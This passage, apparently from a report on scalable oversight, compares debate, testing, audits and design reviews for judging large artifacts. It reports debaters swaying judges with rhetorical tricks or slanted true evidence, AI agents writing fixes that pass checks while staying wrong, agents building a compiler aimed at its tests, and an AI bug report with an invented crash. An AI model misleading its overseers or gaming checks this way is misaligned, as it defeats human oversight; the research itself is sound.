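Karpinska and colleagues also gave GPT-4o excerpts of about 285 words each instead of the whole book. A search program picked excerpts whose wording matched the claim. On a set of pairs that all the leading models had attempted, GPT-4o scored 28.9% with five excerpts, 46.5% with 25, 51.0% with 50 and 58.2% with the whole book. A debater who knew the book would probably choose better passages than a program that matches words.

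Those models are long out of date. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on long lists of short texts, with questions such as which category was the most common. Most models scored below 50% when the list ran to 128,000 tokens, or roughly 96,000 words. Even when four of the models were given the category of every item, their scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the mistakes came from picking out the relevant items and counting them.

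Scores have since improved, especially for models that can use tools. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 Oolong questions of this length. It scored 64% when it read the text directly and up to 86% as an agent that could run commands. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports 81% and 90% for two older models, across a range of lengths, when agents could pass parts of the work to other agents. These questions suit such methods because, as Bertsch and colleagues note, a system could label each item separately and count the labels with a program.

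In a debate, the debaters find the evidence and the judge only has to combine it. *MemLens* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Some of its questions required a model to count things, add up amounts or match pictures from three to eight separate conversations. Given only the relevant facts and pictures, GPT-5.4 answered all of these questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90% correctly. Most systems that had to work from the full history of conversations scored below 30%, although many of them were weaker models.

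Ordinary search tools can't easily replace the debaters. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) found that such tools retrieve at least one relevant passage far more reliably than all the passages a question requires. In short texts, where there was little to search, every leading model tested combined two facts and cited both with at least 98% accuracy.

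A current AI judge could therefore probably combine twenty well-chosen facts if it knew the rule for combining them. The evidence about novels is less encouraging, but also older. In *NovelHopQA* (2025), accuracy fell as the number of linked facts a question required rose from one to four. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a novel's plot, its setting and how much time passes. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, though the work first appeared in 2025 and the models are now old. No model in these tests had to judge whether a book was slack.

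### What sways judges

A judge who can combine the evidence may still be swayed by how the debaters present it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI models debate four short detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side also used a rhetorical trick: anchoring the judge on early information, committing logical fallacies, using jargon or arguing at greater length. Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story.

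The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right (with a wide margin of error, from 2.9 to 14.2 points). The experiment was too small to show that any of the four tricks worked by itself. The 8.6-point figure probably overstates the effect of an average trick, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. Only 30% of the people who saw a trick could identify which side had used it. Those who could chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

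Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the order was fixed for each story, so this compares two stories with two others. Some of the gap could be because one pair was harder.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, participants judged a claim about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate about it and judged it again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, whereas consultancy left it at about 50%. AI judges gained little in most settings. When not told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Each debate covered one factual claim, with turns limited to 100 words, so the judges never had to weigh twenty excerpts.

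A debater can also mislead a judge without any false statements or tricks. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that the framing of true evidence affects how people interpret it, and that a debater can often choose among many true, winning arguments. In their example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also forms a belief about the cause that nobody has challenged.

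Their theorems are about hints of this kind, not wrong verdicts, but the mechanism matters for any case built from many pieces. In their model, a debater shifts each of a long series of estimates slightly in the same direction. Each shift is too small for the opponent to challenge, but the information they convey adds up. Holland and colleagues therefore propose letting the opponent challenge the average error over the last N rounds. Accidental errors tend to cancel out in the average, so this can expose a consistent slant √N times smaller, or five times smaller over 25 rounds.

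The editor's descriptions of the twenty scenes could have the same problem. If each makes its scene sound slightly duller than it is, the author will look petty for objecting to any one of them, so the author needs to be able to object to all twenty at once.

### Committing to the way excerpts combine

Optimists reply that a debater can write out how the excerpts combine, as in the formal protocols, so the judge only has to check one disputed step.

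This works well for costs, as the clinic's budget showed. Suppose the clinic can spend $60,000 on equipment, and a critic lists twenty purchases that come to $66,000, with a running total after each. If the author disputes line 12, which adds a $3,400 examination table to the previous total of $36,100, the judge only has to look up one price and do one addition.

The author can also dispute the rule. If the supplier gives 15% off to anyone who buys all twenty items, the real cost is $56,100 and the plan is within budget. The prices then affect each other, but the author can show this by citing the discount in the supplier's contract.

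The editor could try the same with the slow scenes, by giving a running score out of 100 for how slow the book is. Suppose the editor's score starts at 20 and rises by three points with each scene, ending at 80. The author agrees that the scenes are quiet but adds only one point for each, ending at 40. Their verdicts are opposite, but the disagreement at each step is too small for a judge to settle, as it was with the plan whose 1,000 steps all had to succeed.

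The running score also leaves out too much. A judge checking line 12 of the equipment list needs to know only that the earlier purchases came to $36,100. But a judge deciding how much the twelfth scene slows the book down needs to know what was in the first eleven, not just that they scored 53. Another dinner is tedious after eleven dinners but may be welcome after eleven battles.

The editor could replace the score with a description, such as "five dinners in a row, and nobody has learned anything new since chapter 12". The author can challenge each part, and the judge can check it. But the judge still has to decide whether a book that fits the description is slow, which is a single judgement about everything at once. If the debaters counted scenes without new information instead, they would have to argue about how many make a book slow.

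Commitments therefore let a judge use any number of excerpts, as long as a short record of the earlier ones contains everything that matters about them. For the novel, they make the judge's task smaller but don't reduce it to one easy step.

### Aids for the judge

A simple way to help judges is to show the excerpts in the order they appear in the artifact, as Michael and colleagues did in their debates about stories. The mock-juror experiments suggest that this makes evidence easier to combine. They also suggest that both sides should get the same treatment, since verdicts moved most when only one side's evidence followed the order of events. Neither group of researchers measured whether the ordering itself made judges more accurate.

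Summaries could give the judge some of the missing context. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models work from summaries of their earlier work. In the most extreme version, a model working on programming tasks rewrote its summary after every action and discarded everything else. Claude Opus 4.5 did at least as well this way as with its full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost only two to three percentage points.

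Summaries always lose something, however. In an example by Belcak and colleagues, a model that keeps summarising a growing series of coin tosses eventually can't report how a particular toss landed. Their remedy is to keep the full record and let the model look things up. A debate could do the same by giving the judge a summary of the novel and letting either side challenge its sentences by pointing to the text. But the models in these experiments summarised for their own use, while a debater writing for a judge has a reason to slant the summary. The experiments didn't test whether an opponent would catch the slant.

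Liu and colleagues suggest that judges work through a checklist covering the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, but they did not test this. They found that people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This doesn't prove that telling judges to look for physical evidence would help, because those people may have been more careful to begin with.

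The evidence for juries is somewhat better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* regrouped its participants' verdicts into small juries, whose majority votes after a debate were right 62.5% of the time. Giving more weight to confident jurors raised this to 65.3%. Discussion among the jurors did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Among AI judges, discussion helped only panels of seven that mixed models and personas, whose accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. In panels of copies of one model, judges tended to adopt the majority's verdict whether or not it was right.

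Voting helps only if jurors are right more often than not and make different mistakes. If eleven jurors judge independently and each has a 58% chance of being right, the majority will be right 71% of the time. If each has only a 41% chance, as people did when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke second, the majority will be right 27% of the time. Jurors who see the same debate are unlikely to make independent mistakes. A scene that seems slow only because the jurors haven't read the earlier chapters will probably seem slow to all eleven.

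## Failing tests, simulations and break-ins as evidence

When the artifact is a program, the judge can often run it instead of combining excerpts. Suppose the constructed shop holds a half-price sale, and a critic orders one item with a list price of $4.25. The shop produces an invoice for $2.13 and an account entry for $2.12. That one order shows that the invoices and the accounts don't always match, even if the judge has read none of the code and the critic doesn't know why they differ.

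The author could have defended the two rounding rules by saying that some other module converts the amounts before they reach the accounts. The test order rules this out because the run includes the effects of the other 398 modules, any of which might change the meaning of the two excerpts. If one of them converted the amounts correctly, the two amounts would have matched.

Programmers call this an end-to-end test. Unit tests, by contrast, check one module at a time, so both rounding modules would pass theirs.

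A failing test also gives an honest debater a way around obfuscated arguments. The order shows that the author's conclusion is wrong, so the critic doesn't have to find the false step in the argument. But this only helps a critic who has found a failing order.

### How a debate would use a test

A debate about the shop could handle tests like this:

1. Before the critic submits anything, both debaters agree on the environment, including the version of the code, its settings, the starting data and how many times to run each test.
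2. The critic submits an input, predicts the result and names the claim about the shop that the result would contradict.
3. The judge runs the input on a fresh copy of the shop and compares the result with the prediction.
4. If the failure appears, the author can argue only that the critic expected the wrong result, or that nobody would ever enter such an input.

Most of the arguing would happen at the last step. Programmers call the source of a test's expected result a test oracle. Here the critic doesn't need to know the correct price, because the test compares two outputs of the same program, but does need the author's claim that the two should match. The author might reply that the accounts may differ from the invoices by a cent, and that a clerk corrects them every month. That reply comes too late if the author began the debate by claiming that the shop charges and records the same amount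 for every order.

### Letting a program look for the failure

In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a program generates many inputs to try to break it. For the shop, the rule would be that the invoice and the account entry always match. Half of all whole-cent prices end in half a cent when halved, and the two rounding rules give different results for half of those. So one price in four exposes the mismatch, and 20 random half-price orders would miss it only about 0.3% of the time.

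Testing with random orders exposes the clash far more often than reading random pairs of modules would, because every order uses both modules together. But the result depends on how the program generates the orders. If it never applies a discount, every price is a whole number of cents, and the shop could pass a million tests despite the clash.

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent test 100 popular Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote and ran the tests, and reported the failures that it thought were genuine. It was instructed to test only properties that developers had explicitly claimed for their code, which is a way of holding them to their commitments. It produced 984 reports, which cost $5.56 each. One concerned a function that was supposed to split a collection of data into chunks but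 kept returning the first chunk, so it failed the test that the chunks should fit back together into the original.

The researchers checked 50 reports by hand, drawn from the 80% that an AI model had scored highest. They judged 56% valid bugs and 32% worth reporting to the maintainers. Of 21 reports that got full marks on a later version of the scoring scale, 18 were valid. Each report was supposed to include a short script that reproduced the failure, so reviewers mostly had to decide whether the failure counted as a bug. The two reviewers often disagreed about this at first, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

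In one report, the agent correctly noted that a function that calculates the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, but it wrongly assumed that this was unintended. The maintainers replied that they had intended it, because the function can use different calendars, though they admitted that it was confusing.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an AI system scored for finding a security flaw only if it submitted an input that triggered the flaw, for example by making the program crash. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven teams' systems searched open-source software for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54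 of them and fixed 43.

Some tasks concerned a recent change to a program. *PatchIsland* (2026) points out that the flaw didn't have to be in the changed lines, because a change might only switch on a feature that exposes an older flaw elsewhere. A reviewer who read only the change could find nothing wrong with it, even though an input would trigger the flaw.

The competition also showed why debaters need to agree on the test environment. One flaw, in a program that manages Linux systems, caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran inputs 100 times by default, while competing systems that tried an input only once discarded valid evidence. Another flaw could be detected only if testers had built the program with a particular error checker, and just one team handled it correctly.

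Inputs that trigger a failure are better for confirming flaws than for ruling them out. The organisers asked the teams to assess 13 warnings like those that automatic code checkers produce, five of which were false. Three teams relied mainly on matching warnings to such inputs. Finding a match could confirm a true warning, but finding none could not refute a false one, because the team might have missed the right input. Two teams that relied mainly on an AI model's judgement assessed all 13 warnings and got nine and ten right.

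Passing a test is also weak evidence that a repair works. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding agents inputs that triggered flaws and had them write fixes. Among the fixes that passed every automatic check, experts found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were still wrong. Some fixes for infinite loops just capped the number of repetitions. A fix to an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at edges. The shop's author could likewise add a special case for orders of $2.125 and leave both rounding rules in place. In the final, the organisers tested each fix against the inputs that all the teams had found. A debate could gain some of this protection by letting the critic submit new inputs after seeing a fix.

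The teams also found some real flaws. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that engineers reproduced 27 before anyone contacted the maintainers. Some findings didn't qualify as security problems. The Apache POI project, for example, tells users to expect any type of error when the software processes documents, so an input that only causes an error doesn't demonstrate a security flaw. The finalists kept searching after the competition, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects.

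### Bug reports with and without a demonstration

The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, have received both unproven and well-demonstrated bug reports written with AI. In slides from October 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg describes an early AI-written report in which the faulty function didn't exist, the debugging session was made up and the crash never happened. He told LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, that about one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, but that the share had fallen to one in 20 or 30. Each false report still took up the team's time. In February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

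In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Many reports now came with a good reproducer, a script or program that triggers the problem. Writing one used to be complicated work for the reporter, but now takes "just a prompt or two". Better AI models may explain much of the improvement, so it isn't clear how much the reproducers contributed.

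In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities with reproducers. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reports that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, called 36 "just bugs" and decided that three weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. In total, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but the maintainers considered most of these problems less serious than reported. This is partly because the project had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

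Once a reproducer settles whether a failure happens, the dispute moves on to whether the failure matters, which can still take a lot of the judge's time. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, and he says that higher-quality reports take longer. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he describes the main maintainers as overloaded and announces that people should report less serious flaws publicly, so that anyone can help assess them. Agreeing beforehand on a standard for what matters should prevent some disputes. For instance, curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives examples of problems that the project doesn't consider vulnerabilities.

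### Minor weaknesses that combine

Several weaknesses can combine into a serious flaw that reviewers miss when they grade each one separately. Suppose the shop has three weaknesses. Strangers can find out staff account names, customers can open a refund page meant for staff, and the page accepts a staff name without asking for a password. A reviewer could reasonably call each one minor, because the names are useless without a page that accepts them, the open page is useless without a staff name, and the missing password check hardly matters if only staff can reach the page. But together the three let a stranger issue refunds, because each judgement relies on a safeguard that another weakness has removed.

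A shop with 40 minor weaknesses has 9,880 sets of three, so nobody is likely to review every combination. An opponent who knows the whole system can look for one that allows an attack. Pointing to the three weaknesses might not convince the judge, because the author could claim some other check would stop the attack. The opponent can answer this with a working demonstration, as with the test order.

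Organisations hire penetration testers to attempt such break-ins with permission. The two sides agree beforehand where the testers start, what they must leave alone and what counts as success. For the shop, the judge could hide a long random code in a record that only the finance team should be able to read, and give the tester an ordinary customer account. If the tester comes back with the code, the judge doesn't need to follow the steps of the break-in to know that the shop's protections have failed. The author can still argue that someone leaked the code or that real attackers wouldn't start with as much access.

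A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but it may give little evidence of how likely the attack is. *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) describes a single flaw, graded high severity by curl's maintainers, in which the program kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. The report included everything needed to reproduce the flaw. In *Daniel's week* of October 16, 2026, Stenberg wrote that it could let an attacker run their own code on someone else's machine, but only after "a long series of bad luck". He expected half his readers to think the danger overstated and half to think it understated, but few responded.

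### Running a plan

People can simulate a plan before carrying it out. A program could work through the clinic plan thousands of times, choosing a random delay for each step, and count how often the clinic opens on schedule. The critic could then show the judge a failed run, such as one in which the X-ray machine arrives late and delays the inspection until after the pharmacist has taken another job.

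Testing the shop meant running the artifact itself. Simulating the clinic also requires a model of the world, and the author can blame a failed run on that model. Suppose the clinic can't open until ten suppliers have delivered, and each has a 90% chance of being on time. All ten will be on time in only 35% of runs if the delays are independent, but in 90% of runs if the only cause of delay is a strike at a port they all use.

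The two models differ about the plan but not about any individual supplier, so the debaters have to argue about whether the suppliers' delays have a common cause. The judge may find this easier to settle than whether the whole plan is sound, because a few shipping contracts could show which suppliers use the same port.

Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million US military exercise, led to a long dispute of this kind. It combined live forces with computer simulation to test new ideas about fighting wars. Marine general Paul Van Riper, who commanded the opposing side, sank much of the simulated US fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and continued the exercise.

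Everyone could agree that the ships sank in the simulation and still disagree about what this proved. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a blog post that presents the organisers' side, argues that the fleet was mostly defenceless and wouldn't normally have been where it was. It also defends refloating the ships, which let the organisers use the remaining days of the exercise.

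Van Riper called the exercise "rigged" (National Security Archive, 2024). After the restart, officials ordered his forces to turn on their anti-aircraft radar so that the US side could destroy it, and not to shoot down approaching aircraft. His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), lists limits on his side's freedom that could affect how the new ideas were evaluated. Those limits made the later US successes much weaker evidence for the plan, because the critic could no longer choose how to attack it.

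The model had already caused problems in an exercise the year before. According to War on the Rocks, that simulation let the US side destroy missiles even though its commander never knew where they were, because it assumed that future sensors would find them. The command in charge then told Congress that the exercise had supported its ideas. A critic in a debate could have singled out the assumption about sensors and asked for evidence.

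### When nothing breaks

Failing to break a system is much weaker evidence than breaking it. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found a single vulnerability in curl. According to AISLE (2026), which sells a rival scanner, other people then started searching, and curl eventually published more vulnerabilities with one release than ever before. On August 24, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Mythos couldn't find any more and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed none.

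*AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes how AISLE ran its own system and sent curl 29 reports. Within days, the maintainers had accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort works for AISLE and has an interest in the comparison, but the maintainers decided which reports to accept. Curl published another 24 vulnerabilities with its October release, including the high-severity memory flaw.

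A search that finds no flaws is stronger evidence that none exist if the testers have shown that they can find flaws of that kind. The teams in the AI Cyber Challenge together missed nine of the 63 planted flaws, or one in seven. Suppose a program has an even chance of containing one similar flaw, and all seven teams' systems search it under the same conditions and find nothing. The chance that the flaw is there then falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 8. This estimate applies only to flaws like the planted ones, most of which the organisers based on past cases. The same systems might miss a much larger share of unfamiliar flaws.

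Random tests will probably miss a rare fault. Ordinary customers might seldom run into it either, but an attacker could look for the order that triggers it.

### A compiler judged by its tests

Tests reveal even less about qualities that don't affect the output, such as how easy the code will be to change. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes having 16 AI agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions in early 2026 and cost about $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler can build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most of the suites programmers use to check compilers.

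Compilers are unusually well suited to testing. Programmers have already written thousands of compiler tests, and older compilers can supply the expected results. Building Linux is also a demanding end-to-end test, because a mistake in almost any part of the compiler could stop Linux from starting.

The software company Modular reviewed the compiler's code and likened it to a competent textbook compiler. But several design choices suggested to the reviewers that the agents had aimed to pass the tests rather than build the general abstractions a person would. They concluded that the compiler wouldn't work well far beyond its test suite, and its list of reported bugs seemed to them to confirm this.

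A critic could test part of this complaint by writing ordinary programs that aren't in the suite and checking whether the compiler fails on them. The developers could also keep some tests hidden from the agents. The complaint about design is harder to prove, because two compilers could give identical results on every program even if one is much harder to extend.

A judge could get some evidence about this by asking for a change. In the shop, the judge might ask a programmer who has never seen the code to make every module round half a cent up, then count the edits and rerun the end-to-end tests. If the code rounds amounts in 14 places, the change will take 14 edits, and missing one could cause another mismatch. The debaters might still disagree about which change is a fair test, because the author would prefer one that the design makes easy and the critic would prefer one that it makes hard.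 The judge could instead pick a few changes at random from the features the shop's owners have already requested.

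## Questioning the author: oral defences and design reviews

The judge could also question the people who built the shop. If the lead engineer says that both modules round half a cent up, the judge can check the code. If the engineer doesn't know how they round, the judge learns only that nobody was keeping track of the rounding, which might still be correct.

### From the author's understanding to the work

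An author's answers are good evidence about a work whose parts fit together only if someone planned them to. A planner who can explain why a clinic must be inspected before it opens, and what happens if the inspector is late, has probably thought about the order of the other steps too. The answers matter even more if the work will have to change, because someone needs to know how changing one part would affect the rest.

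An author's answers can hide a flaw or suggest one that isn't there. A fluent planner could explain all 500 steps of a plan without ever adding up the costs. A novelist might be right to keep a slow chapter without being able to say why it belongs, since authors, like editors, have tacit knowledge.

AI weakens the connection between how well people can answer questions about a work and whether it is sound, because a work can now be sound without anyone understanding it. For example, a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be valid even if experts could not follow its outline. Suppose half of all codebases are sound, and that 80% of the engineers behind sound ones can answer a set of questions, compared with 40% of those behind flawed ones. A good performance then raises the probability that the code is sound from 50% to 67%, and a poor one lowers it to 25%. If an AI system wrote the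 code and the engineers studied it afterwards, the two rates might be nearly equal, in which case the engineers' answers would barely change that probability.

### The doctoral oral examination

In a doctoral oral examination, a candidate defends a thesis before examiners who have read it. The examiners might ask why the candidate chose a method, what evidence would have changed the conclusion, or how a result in one chapter affects a claim in another. If an answer is vague, they can follow up immediately. Unlike the judge in a debate, they know the whole work, so the questioning only has to supplement their reading.

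An oral examination is reliable if a second panel would reach the same verdict. Two panels can reach different verdicts even when they agree on what counts as a good answer, because they ask different questions. If a candidate made 30 important decisions and can't justify three of them, a panel that asks about ten at random has a 28% chance of missing all three. Two such panels would disagree 40% of the time about whether the candidate had any decisions they couldn't justify. If each panel asked about 20 decisions, they would disagree only 6% of the time.

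Examiners can also judge the same answer differently, or mistake confidence for knowledge, and asking more questions won't necessarily help. AI systems can now conduct spoken examinations, which makes it cheaper to ask more questions or to examine the same person twice and compare the grades. But two grades from one model might agree because the model made the same mistake both times, so people would also need to grade some of the recordings.

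### Auditing people's understanding of AI-produced research

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which are oral examinations for the staff of AI companies. Each audit covers one contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, even if hundreds of AI agents worked on it. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it.

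The auditors study the code, the results and the records of decisions before they tell the team about the audit. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, how it fails and how it has changed. The team must understand the design, code and process thoroughly and know the findings well. They don't have to explain the inner workings of an AI model better than the rest of the industry can.

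Bodkin and colleagues try to guard against both ways a performance can mislead. To catch people who have crammed, auditors can depart from their agenda, and they look for evidence that team members understood the work when they approved it. Team members must disclose anything they learned later. To protect people who speak badly, auditors make allowances for anxiety, disability and language, and repeat answers back to check that they have understood.

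A single critical gap fails an audit, and the team must then fix the problem before any system that depends on the contribution can be released. A 99% chance of catching at least one failure takes 17 random audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. The audits might also improve the research. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

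The grading rule can miss flaws that span the whole artifact, because the team passes if at least one person can answer each question adequately. In the shop, one engineer might know exactly how amounts are rounded on invoices and another how they are rounded in the accounts, while neither knows that the two rules clash. The audit does cover how components work together, but an auditor would have to ask about these two to expose the clash.

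### Reviews in which the reviewers must answer

Reviewers can also approve work that they haven't understood. Parnas and Weiss (1985), in *Active Design Reviews*, describe a method for preventing this, which they used at the US Naval Research Laboratory while redeveloping the flight software of the A-7E aircraft. In a conventional review, people receive a mass of documents a few weeks ahead, read what they can and then discuss the design in a large meeting. Anyone who feels lost can avoid embarrassment by keeping quiet. In an active review, the designers put the questions and the reviewers have to answer them from the documents:

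1. The designers list the assumptions behind each module, including those that its description only implies.
2. They plan a separate review for each type of problem and choose reviewers with the right expertise. For the A-7E, experts on a device checked whether the assumptions would also hold for a likely replacement, while programmers checked whether the assumptions matched the functions in the design.
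3. Each reviewer completes a questionnaire.
4. The designers read the answers and meet the reviewer, who may have to defend them.

Reviewers can too easily answer "yes" when asked whether some assumption justifies a function, so the questionnaire has them answer, "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" *Active Reviews for Intermediate Designs* (Clements, 2000) gives more examples, such as having reviewers write a short program that uses the design for a particular task, where in a conventional review they might be asked whether the design is sufficient.

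Listing the assumptions also turns some global flaws into contradictions between two lines. Parnas and Weiss mention design statements that make different assumptions about the direction of an angle, much like two rules for rounding half a cent. A reviewer asked whether the shop's modules round consistently could answer "yes" without opening any of them. It would be better to ask the reviewer to write down what each module does with $2.125 and cite the line.

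Someone still has to think to ask about half a cent. Parnas and Weiss recognised this problem and had a few people review the whole design, in case the questionnaires had left something out. They report finding many more errors than a conventional review would have, but give no figures.

### Following one change or failure through a system

The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) is a way to review the overall structure of a software system by asking how particular events would affect it. As Clements outlines it, users, testers, maintainers and others with an interest in the system propose scenarios and vote on which matter most. A scenario could be a new feature, a sudden rise in demand or a broken machine. The architect then traces each chosen scenario through all the components it affects, while the reviewers ask questions.

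In one such review, the system was to link an army commander's computer by radio with those of up to 25 soldiers. One soldier's computer would serve as the backup. The reviewers asked what would happen if the commander's computer failed. To take over, another machine would need the mission plans, the orders, data about the surroundings, and every soldier's position and supplies. Sending all this over the slow radio link would take about 216 seconds, during which nobody else could use the link. The requirements set no limit on this delay.

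The reviewers also found that the design had no way to appoint a second backup, so two well-aimed hits would disable the whole system. An enemy could work out which two machines to hit without decrypting any messages, because the commander's computer and its backup exchanged far more data than any other pair. Adding backups would hide this pattern and help the system survive, but would use more of the radio link's capacity.

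These weaknesses could exist even if every component worked as its designers intended. The contractor was worried about changes to message formats and proposed no scenarios about speed or failure at the first meeting. If the reviewers had only asked the contractor to explain the design, it might have done so very well.

A scenario spans components, so it can reveal flaws that separate reviews of each component would miss. Such a review also takes fairly little effort, typically 10 to 40 working days in total for the project's staff. But a one-day session can examine at most about 15 scenarios or groups of scenarios, so the review will probably miss a flaw that appears only in a situation nobody proposes or votes for.

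### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, and the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints had never flown below 53°F. Thiokol's managers reversed the advice that night, a joint leaked during the launch, and all seven astronauts died.

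The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, took testimony about the teleconference. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had argued on the call that cold would slow the sealing of the joints. When asked to quantify his concern, he couldn't. Somebody pointed out that soot had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak at 53°F had been much worse, but he had no further data to support his view. He was right about the danger, but he did badly under questioning.

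Much stronger evidence was available in the record of earlier flights. The managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with O-ring damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Commission also counted the flights without damage:

| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

Across all 24 flights, damage occurred on all four cold flights but only three of the 20 warm ones (15%). The seven damaged flights don't show much by themselves. If temperature made no difference, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest flights would be about 1 in 300. This makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is, because the line between cold and warm was chosen after seeing the data. Statisticians who later analysed the flight record estimated that the risk of a catastrophic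 joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the actual launch temperature, compared with at least 2% at 60°F.

The best evidence of danger included 17 flights on which the O-rings were undamaged. None of those flights would have seemed worrying on its own, and a debater arguing that the joints were dangerous might not have thought to mention them. In an active review, the reviewers could have asked the engineers to list every flight with its temperature and any damage, and the answer wouldn't have depended on how well Boisjoly argued.

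The participants had also reversed the usual burden of proof. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, told the Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, noted that nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held. It would have been fairer to ask whether anyone could show that the launch was safe enough.

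It is less clear how much blame the engineers deserve for the missing comparison. Responding to Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) argue that the engineers had asked for the data they needed to find the cause of the leak at 53°F and had not received it. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but he also testified to the Commission about months of trying to get more data. If the data had never been collected, no method of questioning could have supplied it.

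### Questioning an AI system about its own work

When the author is an AI system, its explanation may not describe how it produced the work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore bases the decision to accept a claim on checks of that claim. A person sets an evidence threshold and a maximum number of rounds, then challenges one detail per round. Each passed check adds evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches the threshold, and rejects it if any check fails or the rounds run out.

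A check counts as evidence only if it has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the system answers. Clarifying questions can help the person choose what to check next, but they don't count as evidence. By this standard, much of an ordinary oral examination provides no evidence about the work.

In the paper's main example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule breaks any of its requirements. If it breaks only one of 100, the organiser would need about 300 random checks to have a 95% chance of catching the problem, so going through all 100 requirements would be quicker. More checks also create more opportunities for human error. If the organiser had a 1% chance of wrongly failing a sound schedule at each check, a perfect schedule would have only a 5% chance of passing all 300.

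The method works much better when each check tests the whole claim. Suppose an AI system says that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third, C. The person picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times r. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and it exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. Five such checks would all miss an error at most about 3% of the time. Nobody knows a comparable check for judging whether a novel's pace is too slow.

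The researchers also ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another about difficult exam questions. With some pairs of models, the answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest, but with others they weren't. In two further tests, the questioner rejected most of the wrong answers that the other model was told to defend. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a person could do the checks.

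### One memory or separate copies

An author who remembers the whole conversation can make later answers fit earlier ones. If the shop's engineer says that refunds and invoices use the same rounding function, and the auditor then asks what that function does, the engineer can invent a description that suits both refunds and invoices. Consistency between the answers is therefore fairly weak evidence that they are true.

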